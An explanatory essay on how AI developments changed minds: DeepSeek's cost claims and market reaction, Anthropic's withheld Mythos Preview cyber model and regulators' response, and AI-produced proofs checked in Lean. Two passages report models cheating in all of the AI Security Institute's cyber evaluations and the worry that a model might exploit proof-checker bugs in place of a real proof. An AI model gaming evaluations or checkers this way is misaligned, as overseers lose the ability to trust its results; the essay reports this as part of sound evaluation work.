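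Readers of the report could check whether V3's stated training time of 2.788 million chip-hours was plausible. The model used 37 billion of its parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to process each word fragment, and it trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per fragment, which gives a total of about 3.3 × 10²⁴. To finish in the stated time, each chip had to perform about 330 trillion calculations a second, roughly a third of its rated speed at ordinary precision. Well-run training often achieves about this rate, so the figure was believable for what it covered.

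Specialists noticed immediately, but investors did not seem to care. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on the day of the release that DeepSeek had trained a leading model on "a joke of a budget".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek offers a preview of R1 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 and the cost figure |
| 6 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares close at a record high |
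| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 with a paper on its training |
| 26 to 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek's app passes ChatGPT to lead Apple's US chart of free apps |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares fall 17 percent |
| 28 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares regain about 9 percent |

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. It gave the model problems, mostly in mathematics and code, whose answers a program could check, and rewarded it for correct answers. The model learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI had previewed such a model, o1, in September 2024. Four months later, R1 scored about as well as o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek charged developers $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output from R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

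R1 therefore gave investors more information in late January than they had at Christmas. But R1 came out on a public holiday, and American markets then traded for three full days before Friday, 24 January, when Nvidia fell by about 3 percent. Over the following weekend, the app reached the top of the chart and everyone in finance seemed to be talking about it, although nothing technical had changed. The app was free and showed the model's reasoning as it worked, whereas OpenAI charged for o1 and showed only a summary. For many people, R1 was the first reasoning model they had tried. A trader who had read the V3 report in December also had little reason to sell until other traders were likely to do the same.

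### What investors and officials concluded

Investors seem to have reasoned that AI companies would need fewer chips if a leading model could be built for a few million dollars. Falls in other shares support this reading. Shares in Constellation Energy and Vistra, American power companies, had risen on hopes of selling electricity to data centres, and they fell even further than Nvidia's.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a comparison others had made about AlphaGo and China. On 27 January, President Donald Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he added that cheaper AI could be a good thing. Italy's data protection authority moved to block DeepSeek's app within days, and Australia banned it from government devices in early February. Both acted over privacy and security concerns, which had little to do with the cost of training.

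People drew opposite lessons from R1 about export controls. Some concluded that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had matched OpenAI despite them. Others replied that the controls were working. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. R1 could not settle the dispute because it was consistent with both views. It was also poor evidence about how the tighter rules of October 2023 would work, because DeepSeek had bought its H800 chips before those rules banned their sale to China.

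### What the cost figure left out

The V3 report said that the $5.576 million covered only the official training run, priced as if DeepSeek had rented the chips, and not earlier research or experiments on designs and data. Many news stories compared the figure with the tens of billions of dollars that American companies were spending on data centres. The comparison was misleading because it left out DeepSeek's own spending on hardware. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had spent well over $1 billion on servers. Headlines also gave the figure as the cost of R1, although it was for V3. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that the extra training for R1 had cost $294,000, a figure that also excluded the cost of the underlying model.

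V3's training cost should be compared with the cost of another company's final training run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a somewhat better model from the previous June, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that figure, V3 was perhaps five to ten times cheaper. Amodei argued that most of this difference was expected, because the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling several-fold a year for some time. He was a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter export controls, so he had reasons to play down its achievement. But his figure came from his own company's accounts, and the trend he described was visible in public prices. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, OpenAI had borne part of the cost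 of developing V3's abilities.

Estimates of DeepSeek's efficiency thus went from too low in December to too high in January, at least among people who took the $6 million as the cost of building an AI company. Engineers who read the report had less to correct, because it listed the excluded costs next to the figure.

### Prices, chips and China's position afterwards

The prediction that cheap models would reduce demand for chips was wrong. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had cited the Jevons paradox to argue the opposite just before chip stocks fell. William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist, observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Nadella had an interest in making this argument, since Microsoft was spending heavily on data centres.

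Spending plans soon supported his view. In the two weeks after 27 January, Meta stood by a plan to invest $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, Google's parent company announced about $75 billion, and Amazon about $100 billion. Reasoning models also added to demand, because writing pages of working before each answer takes far more computing per question. Nvidia's shares had passed their January peak by the end of June, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion. By late 2026 a given level of performance cost a small fraction of what it had when R1 appeared, yet AI companies were committing much more money to computing than before.

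The belief that China had nearly caught up proved more accurate, though still only partly right. Many Americans had assumed that China was a year or more behind, but R1 came out four months after OpenAI's o1, and the gap did not widen greatly afterwards. In late 2026 the best models that anyone could download were Chinese, but they were some months behind the strongest American models, and Chinese companies had much less computing power to train their successors.

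## Claude Mythos Preview, a model shown to few in April 2026

ChatGPT and R1 changed people's minds largely because anyone could try them. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that almost nobody could try. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that the company would not release it to the public. Within two weeks Mythos dominated discussion at a meeting of the world's finance ministers and central bankers, although most of the European regulators involved had not tested it. Security specialists, most of whom also had no access, disagreed about how new its abilities were.

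### What Anthropic showed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that within weeks Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could exploit), including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. Through the project of the same name, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix their flaws before attackers had similar tools.

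Outsiders could check only a little of this. Anthropic described three flaws that developers had already fixed, so specialists could examine those for themselves. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But about 99 percent of the flaws had not yet been fixed, and publishing them would have helped attackers. For many of these, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the document is released, anyone can confirm that Anthropic had written it by 7 April. Until then, readers could not judge how serious the flaw was.

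Anthropic also published a 245-page system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. It included test scores well above those of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Some partners supplied statements, but not all of these gave evidence about the model. JPMorgan's security chief, for example, endorsed the project as a "unique, early stage opportunity to evaluate" AI tools for defence, but did not say what the bank had found.

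### The financial regulators' response

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to warn them about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Officials had arranged the meeting at short notice, though many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event.

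The meeting's timing makes it very unlikely to have been a response to the public announcement. Anthropic had already been discussing the model with US officials, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell considers the meeting "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions". So the most powerful audience seems to have changed its mind in private, before the public had heard of Project Glasswing. The Treasury and the Fed did not comment to Bloomberg, so it is unclear what Anthropic had shown them.

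Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. On 10 April he added that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision, which would last until it had better safeguards. Both accounts may be true, but each party had an obvious reason to take credit for the restriction.

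Other countries followed quickly. The Bank of Canada met major Canadian banks on 10 April, and the Bank of England was reportedly planning a similar meeting. At the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Washington the following week, many policymakers wanted to discuss only Mythos. Most had expected to talk about the war in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called Mythos "a very serious challenge for all of us", and the IMF's deputy head, Dan Katz, said that cyber risk would be an essential part of the international agenda for months.

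The changed agenda is evidence that officials were paying attention, but it is harder to say how far their beliefs moved. Regulators had worried about cyberattacks for years and already made banks hold capital against them. François-Louis Michaud, the head of the European Banking Authority, said that his agency was "not starting from scratch". Officials seem to have changed how soon they expected AI to make such attacks much easier. They said so within days, so they were not dating the change in hindsight, but there is no record of what they had expected in March.

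### Whom the officials trusted

Some US authorities reportedly had access to Mythos by mid-April, but most European regulators did not, and some complained that Anthropic had not kept them informed. Bailey warned of the threat but said that regulators still needed to evaluate it. A European banker was more guarded: "If what they say is true then it is obviously serious."

Officials without access had to rely on people who had used the model. Some of these people were fairly credible. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said Mythos "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed", and banks don't usually gain by advertising weaknesses in their systems. The US government had reason to doubt Anthropic, since the two were in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was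 about the financial system and unrelated to that dispute.

The British government's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos and had been running the same cyber tests on AI models since 2023, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models directly instead of relying on Anthropic's description. Its first results came out on 13 April, six days after Bessent and Powell had met the bankers.

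A demonstration evidently doesn't have to be public to move officials, provided that they trust some of the people who saw it.

### The dispute over hype

Some commentators outside the field were even more alarmed than the regulators. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that superintelligent AI was "arriving faster than anticipated, at least in this area", as quoted in Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*. Many specialists were calmer. In American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*, Alex Stamos, a security expert at a start-up, called Anthropic's framing a "marketing schtick", and the investor Ramez Naam called the release "relatively normal". In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology said that a large fraction of cybersecurity professors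 thought Mythos was "pretty much what was expected". Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world.

This fits Collins and Evans's idea that distance lends enchantment, although most of these specialists were also at a distance, since they had not used the model. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, bet that it was "probably not as bad as they say" but acknowledged that he hadn't been able to try it. Most sceptics of Mythos had to argue from what Anthropic and its partners chose to publish, whereas doubters after the ImageNet contest could test the winning method themselves.

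The suspicion about motives was reasonable. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling customers how powerful it is, and critics had seen OpenAI withhold its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and release it later. Project Glasswing also let Anthropic put its model in front of some of the world's largest companies, with up to $100 million of free use before participants had to pay. Martin noted that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity", and Swire said the same incentive applied to security vendors and heads of corporate security. These incentives don't make the claims false, but the announcement alone was weak evidence for them, because a company with a less impressive model would have had reasons to say something similar.

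The most widely cited technical objection came from the security firm AISLE, which tested eight cheaper models on two of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight recognised one flaw, but only one model fully identified the other, the old OpenBSD flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a professional security tester, explains why this shows less than many people thought. AISLE had pointed the models to the relevant code and hinted at what to look for, whereas Anthropic had essentially asked Mythos to find a vulnerability somewhere in a whole program. When another firm, Semgrep, gave leading models only the right files and asked them to find vulnerabilities, none found either flaw. AISLE also did not test whether its models could build working exploits.

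*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* also notes that AISLE sells a product for finding vulnerabilities and that Bruce Schneier advises the company. Schneier, a prominent security expert, cited AISLE's work when he called Mythos "marketing hype". So the sceptics had commercial interests too. AISLE's broader argument is still plausible. In The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, says he thinks many adequate models searching everywhere will find more vulnerabilities than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

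### Tests by the AI Security Institute

The first independent results supported Anthropic's general claim but not the worst fears. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes exercises in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model had completed before April 2025. The institute also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, and was the first model to finish the whole attack.

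A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", represented an industrial site. The institute tested a newer version of Mythos in May, after OpenAI had released a rival, GPT-5.5.

| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

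In these simulations, the attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the attacker faces no penalty for setting off alarms. Martin compared this to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. Large banks presumably have well-defended networks, so the result did not answer the regulators' main question.

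The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, read the evaluation as supporting Anthropic's claims about finding vulnerabilities. That goes a little too far, because the institute mostly tested attacks on practice systems its staff knew to be vulnerable, while Anthropic's most striking claim was about finding unknown flaws in real software.

The tests are more useful for judging whether Mythos merely continued earlier progress. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures models by the longest tasks they can complete 80 percent of the time, with length defined as the time a human would need. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend. Swire's colleagues were therefore right that steady, rapid progress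 would have produced such a model before long, but it arrived sooner than the trend implied. It can't be said how much sooner, because Mythos completed the institute's six longest tasks on every attempt. In July the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which made all the models' scores a little harder to interpret.

### What the partners found

On 22 May, in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and judged the rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. Anthropic also reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

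Anthropic had also used Mythos to scan more than a thousand open-source projects, whose code is public. Mythos rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as serious. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the full set would be serious, so a count of "thousands" was still justified.

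The best counterexample is cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, expected Mythos to find a long list of vulnerabilities, but it found only a minor one, although other AI tools had earlier found a dozen or more. He called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". But cURL is unusually well checked and does far less than a browser, so there may have been little left to find. Firefox is probably a better guide to large, complicated programs, but the cURL result is a good reason not to assume that every program has many undiscovered vulnerabilities.

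Flaws also proved harder to fix than to find, and a head start helps defenders little if they can't make repairs. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious open-source flaws by 22 May, and that developers had fixed 75. Some of the other reports were only weeks old, but several maintainers said they were overwhelmed, and a few asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

### How long the lead lasted

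GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, weakened the case that Mythos was unique by matching its first version on "The Last Ones" within weeks. Mythos kept a clearer advantage at building exploits. On ExploitBench, a test that uses flaws in a browser component, Mythos achieved the most severe outcome for 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so for one or two. Anthropic had supported the test's development, which is a reason for some caution, but the security firm XBOW also found Mythos much better at spotting flaws by reading code. GPT-5.5 was considerably cheaper, and XBOW thought it the better choice for most purposes.

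Models that anyone can download matter more for Project Glasswing, because their developers can't withdraw them or monitor their use. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and two security firms found it on par with leading American models on some tests, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a broader comparison published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute, placed GLM-5.2 level only with closed models released four to seven months earlier, before Mythos. The institute also counted Mythos and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps it had seen, and warned that open models might not match those jumps after the usual delay.

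Anthropic meanwhile widened access, adding about 150 organisations on 2 June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it replaced the scheme with a programme that let security professionals apply for different levels of access.

### Federal involvement in model releases

The US government was testing AI models before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, had voluntary agreements with developers to examine their models before release, a process that began under President Biden, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But President Trump had revoked Biden's AI safety requirements on his first day in office, and in March 2026 his administration asked Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome.

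The White House's attitude changed within weeks of the announcement. In late April, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for a formal federal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The White House was also drafting guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's new models despite the Pentagon's designation. This is a good sign that officials had really changed their minds, because they were working around the government's own position. The effort had little effect at first. On 10 June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that agency technology leaders still had no clear direction on how to get or use the model.

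Trump scrapped one version of an executive order in May after industry objected, then signed another on 2 June. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most powerful models before release. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order bars using it to create mandatory licensing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had argued for the short period and against requiring developers to take part, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

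Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described the order as a sharp turn, while CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that concern about Mythos had done "very little to change the overall approach". They were using different baselines. The order clearly departs from the policy of January 2025, but it imposes no obligations.

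Not all of this is equally due to Mythos. The meetings of American and Canadian bankers were explicitly about the model, as was the European Commission's agreement with Anthropic to get access to it, which was confirmed on 1 June according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

The executive order is a less certain case. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* calls it clearly a response to Mythos "and other increasingly powerful frontier models". A security company director quoted in CPO Magazine says that Mythos "accelerated" a return to scrutiny, which fits the dates better than Mythos having started it. The order's content also suggests a link to Mythos. CIO Dive describes a review meant to give the government and operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models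 so that they can prepare, much as Project Glasswing did for its partners. Mythos very probably hastened the order and focused it on cybersecurity. But GPT-5.5 appeared the same month with similar abilities, so a similar order might well have followed even if Anthropic had said nothing. The order's voluntary form owes more to Sacks and the industry than to Mythos.

The link is weaker still for the detailed testing framework, which the White House finished in August, after several more powerful models had come out. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Adam Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although the order said it was not one. Outsiders could not tell which models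 the framework covered, or whether it stopped American companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

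## AI proofs and the mathematicians in 2026

Between July and November 2026, AI models disproved the Jacobian conjecture, helped solve a million-dollar problem about fluid flow, and proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. They also resolved or advanced hundreds of less famous problems. Anyone with the right software could check several of these results, whereas most outsiders had to take Anthropic's word about Mythos. Researchers who had seen AI as a promising assistant at the start of the year were wondering by autumn whether anyone would need them to prove theorems.

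### What mathematicians expected

In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described how GPT-5 had helped with a proof after giving several wrong answers. He wrote that AI "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" but could help people who were stuck and otherwise knew what they were doing (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a November 2025 paper in which mathematicians tested AlphaEvolve, a Google system, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. In April 2026 Terence Tao of UCLA, probably the most famous living mathematician, said that such systems were good at searching big lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit", but cautioned that their successes were scattered among many unreported failures.

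First Proof, in early 2026, was a more systematic test. An eleven-person team took ten lemmas, minor results used to prove larger theorems, from its members' unreleased papers. OpenAI's model seemed to prove five and Google's six, and together they solved eight at least in part. The best public models had solved two. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (March 2026) that the performance was "higher than I expected". He also said the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", and that he did not expect to be useless in five years.

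Some mathematicians rated the models more highly. Ken Ono told Scientific American that in some ways they were "already outperforming most of our best graduate students". But he was still comparing AI with students, and nobody quoted here suggested that AI would settle a famous conjecture within months.

| 2026 | Result | Who or what produced it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | The Jacobian conjecture is false | Anthropic's Claude Fable | A short formula |
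| 8 September | A smooth fluid flow can break down | OpenAI and Anthropic models with mathematicians, in disputed shares | A 166-page paper, which OpenAI's model had also checked by machine |
| 6 October | Full or partial solutions to 372 open problems | An unreleased OpenAI model | 722 papers, about 45 percent of them with some machine-checkable code |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude | 17 million lines of machine-checkable code |

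### The Jacobian conjecture and the Philadelphia congress

The run of famous results began in May, when OpenAI published a counterexample to a Paul Erdős conjecture open since 1946. Many mathematicians considered it AI's most significant result so far, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In July Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939.

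The conjecture is about functions that move points using polynomials, which are formulas made only of addition and multiplication. One such function sends the point (x, y) to (x + y², y). It is easy to reverse, since an output (u, v) must have come from the point (u − v², v). The function that sends (x, y) to (x², y) cannot be reversed, because it sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0).

The Jacobian determinant, which is calculated from a function's derivatives, measures how much the function stretches or shrinks the area around each point. Where it is zero, the function squashes the area. For the first function above, the determinant is 1 everywhere. For the second it is 2x, which is zero when x is zero. The conjecture said that if a polynomial function's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function reverses it. The conjecture applied to any number of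 variables, which were usually taken to be complex numbers.

A disproof needs only one function, whereas a proof would have had to cover infinitely many. To check the disproof, a reader computes the determinant from the formula and confirms that all the variables cancel, leaving a non-zero number. The reader then finds two different points that the function sends to the same place, which shows that it has no inverse. Software can do this algebra, so nobody has to trust the AI or know how it found the formula.

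The formula was short enough to fit in a social media post. It appeared days before the International Congress of Mathematicians, which meets every four years and was in Philadelphia in 2026. According to Howlett's *The summer AI ate math*, Tao told the congress on 24 July that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Howlett writes that ChatGPT had just solved two other major problems, and that a few months earlier any of the three results could have won a young mathematician a tenure-track job.

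Tao had spoken of low-hanging fruit only three months before. But the crisis he described concerned what mathematicians value and how they work, rather than how good the models were. Many at the congress still thought that AI better than people at all of mathematics was in the future. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, even those who thought this might eventually happen objected to the idea that mathematics would then be "solved".

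The counterexample also left room for doubt about AI's abilities. Finding one formula is partly a matter of search, which computers have long been good at, whereas many great theorems need a long chain of new ideas. In August, Schneier still argued in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Schneier is a security expert, so this isn't evidence of what mathematicians believed. In a Washington Post report that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reprinted that month, Litt said that the profession urgently needed to adapt. He had already complained in March that its institutions were not doing so.

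### A Millennium Prize problem

The next result, announced on 8 September, was a long proof about one of the seven "Millennium Prize" problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for the solution of each in 2000, and only one had been solved since. This problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with some quantity such as speed becoming infinite. The announced answer was that it can, at least if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

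Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, reports that OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing for its solution, and that probably no human had yet read and understood it. OpenAI and Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had worked on the problem with Alpöge, gave very different accounts of who had contributed what. Both agreed that the solution built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The dispute matters for judging AI's abilities as well as for credit, because a correct proof does not necessarily show how much of it came from a machine.

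Aaronson's post of 15 September is the clearest public change of mind. He wrote that twenty years earlier, he and his colleagues would have said the time to panic about AI was when it solved a Millennium problem, which it now had. He conceded that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had long warned that AI would be civilisation's greatest challenge, "was *right*" and that he himself had been wrong. He no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem.

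His account of what people thought in 2006 relies on memory, but his September 2025 comment is on record. He at first doubted that AI could write a whole paper, and a year later he doubted that mathematics would need his proofs.

### OpenAI's October release

Three weeks later, OpenAI published 722 papers at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 successes as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases. About a fifth of the successes were counterexamples, so a search for a single odd object could not explain most of them.

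The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that a single AI agent had produced almost all of them from a single prompt. Outsiders could not confirm this for most of the results, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten.

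The most admired result was a proof of a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI said the proof had not come from its usual procedure. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which become rarer among larger numbers. A simple formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number n, and the hypothesis implies that the error is never much more than the square root of n. OpenAI's model proved a weaker limit, roughly n to the power 7/8. If n is 10²⁴ (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), this allows an error of about 10²¹, while the full hypothesis allows about 10¹², ignoring smaller factors. The new limit was still far stronger than any proved before. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, said that "no one ever imagined" proving it without proving the full hypothesis too.

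The website Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected comments in the days after the release. Tim Santens had thought the partial Riemann result "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his favourite techniques in "deeply creative" solutions to two unrelated problems. Xiaolei Wu, who works in group theory, saw almost all of the field's major open problems on the list. Wu had expected such a day, "but maybe something like one year later". The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University saying that one of the proofs would have won a human "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics.

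People who chose to send in comments are not a representative sample of mathematicians. Wu also noticed colleagues insisting that the problems solved in their own fields had not been very important. But some of the most astonished people were those who knew the problems best, presumably because they knew how much effort had failed to solve them. This goes against Collins and Evans's idea that specialists make up their minds more slowly than outsiders.

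One of them was Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked for years to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even finding a good approximate answer is very hard. In messages that Aaronson published in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help" and its central construction "some alien craziness". She still thought there was a lot to learn from it.

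By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 papers and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the number theorist Kevin Buzzard's blog, attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error. None of the withdrawn papers had come with a machine-checked proof. The withdrawal rate is very low, but it could rise, since experts had not yet read most of the papers closely.

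### What a machine check adds

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) explains that people could in theory do this checking by hand, but a proof written in this much detail has too many steps.

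Human referees have to understand a proof before they can vouch for it, and few people could referee a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Boyle's readers had to imagine his air pump, but anyone who doubts a Lean proof can repeat the check with a computer and some patience, without knowing any number theory.

A passing check can still mislead people if the code proves something other than what the paper says. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from Buzzard's blog quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its code proved only a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more than it did, but readers could easily assume that any paper with Lean code was certainly correct.

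The other danger is a bug in the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which raised the worry that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had never seen a model try this without being told to. He wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

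On 20 November, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a broader version of it, written entirely in Lean code. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof was probably longer than all the Lean code humans had ever written. Volunteers verified it in about a day, though nobody could have read it in that time.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. On the day of the announcement, Sutherland published results from MIT in *Verification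 files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), including a check of all 175,187 files.

Before the communities reported, Aaronson (2026) bet in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof would stand. He noted that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. He also thought that mathematicians would probably need years to extract the ideas and explain them in their own terms, and that they would not be satisfied until they had.

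Checking the proof in Lean therefore settled whether the theorem was true much faster than refereeing could have. Alpöge wrote that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude", but a proof checker can't show how much each of them contributed.

### Disputes over value, credit and conduct

Many of the angriest responses did not deny that AI could prove theorems. The Association for Human Mathematics, founded in September, asks its members not to work for AI companies or publish text written by AI (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026). Its response to the October release (*Statements*, 2026) describes the papers as "purporting to contain solutions", which leaves their correctness open, but its main complaints are about conduct. It says that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and calls the release "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship.

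The association also accused OpenAI of ignoring its own advisory group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. According to the association, the group had said companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. Aaronson says OpenAI published the results on the group's recommendation. Both accounts could be true, since advisers may oppose such tests and still prefer that a company share results it already has.

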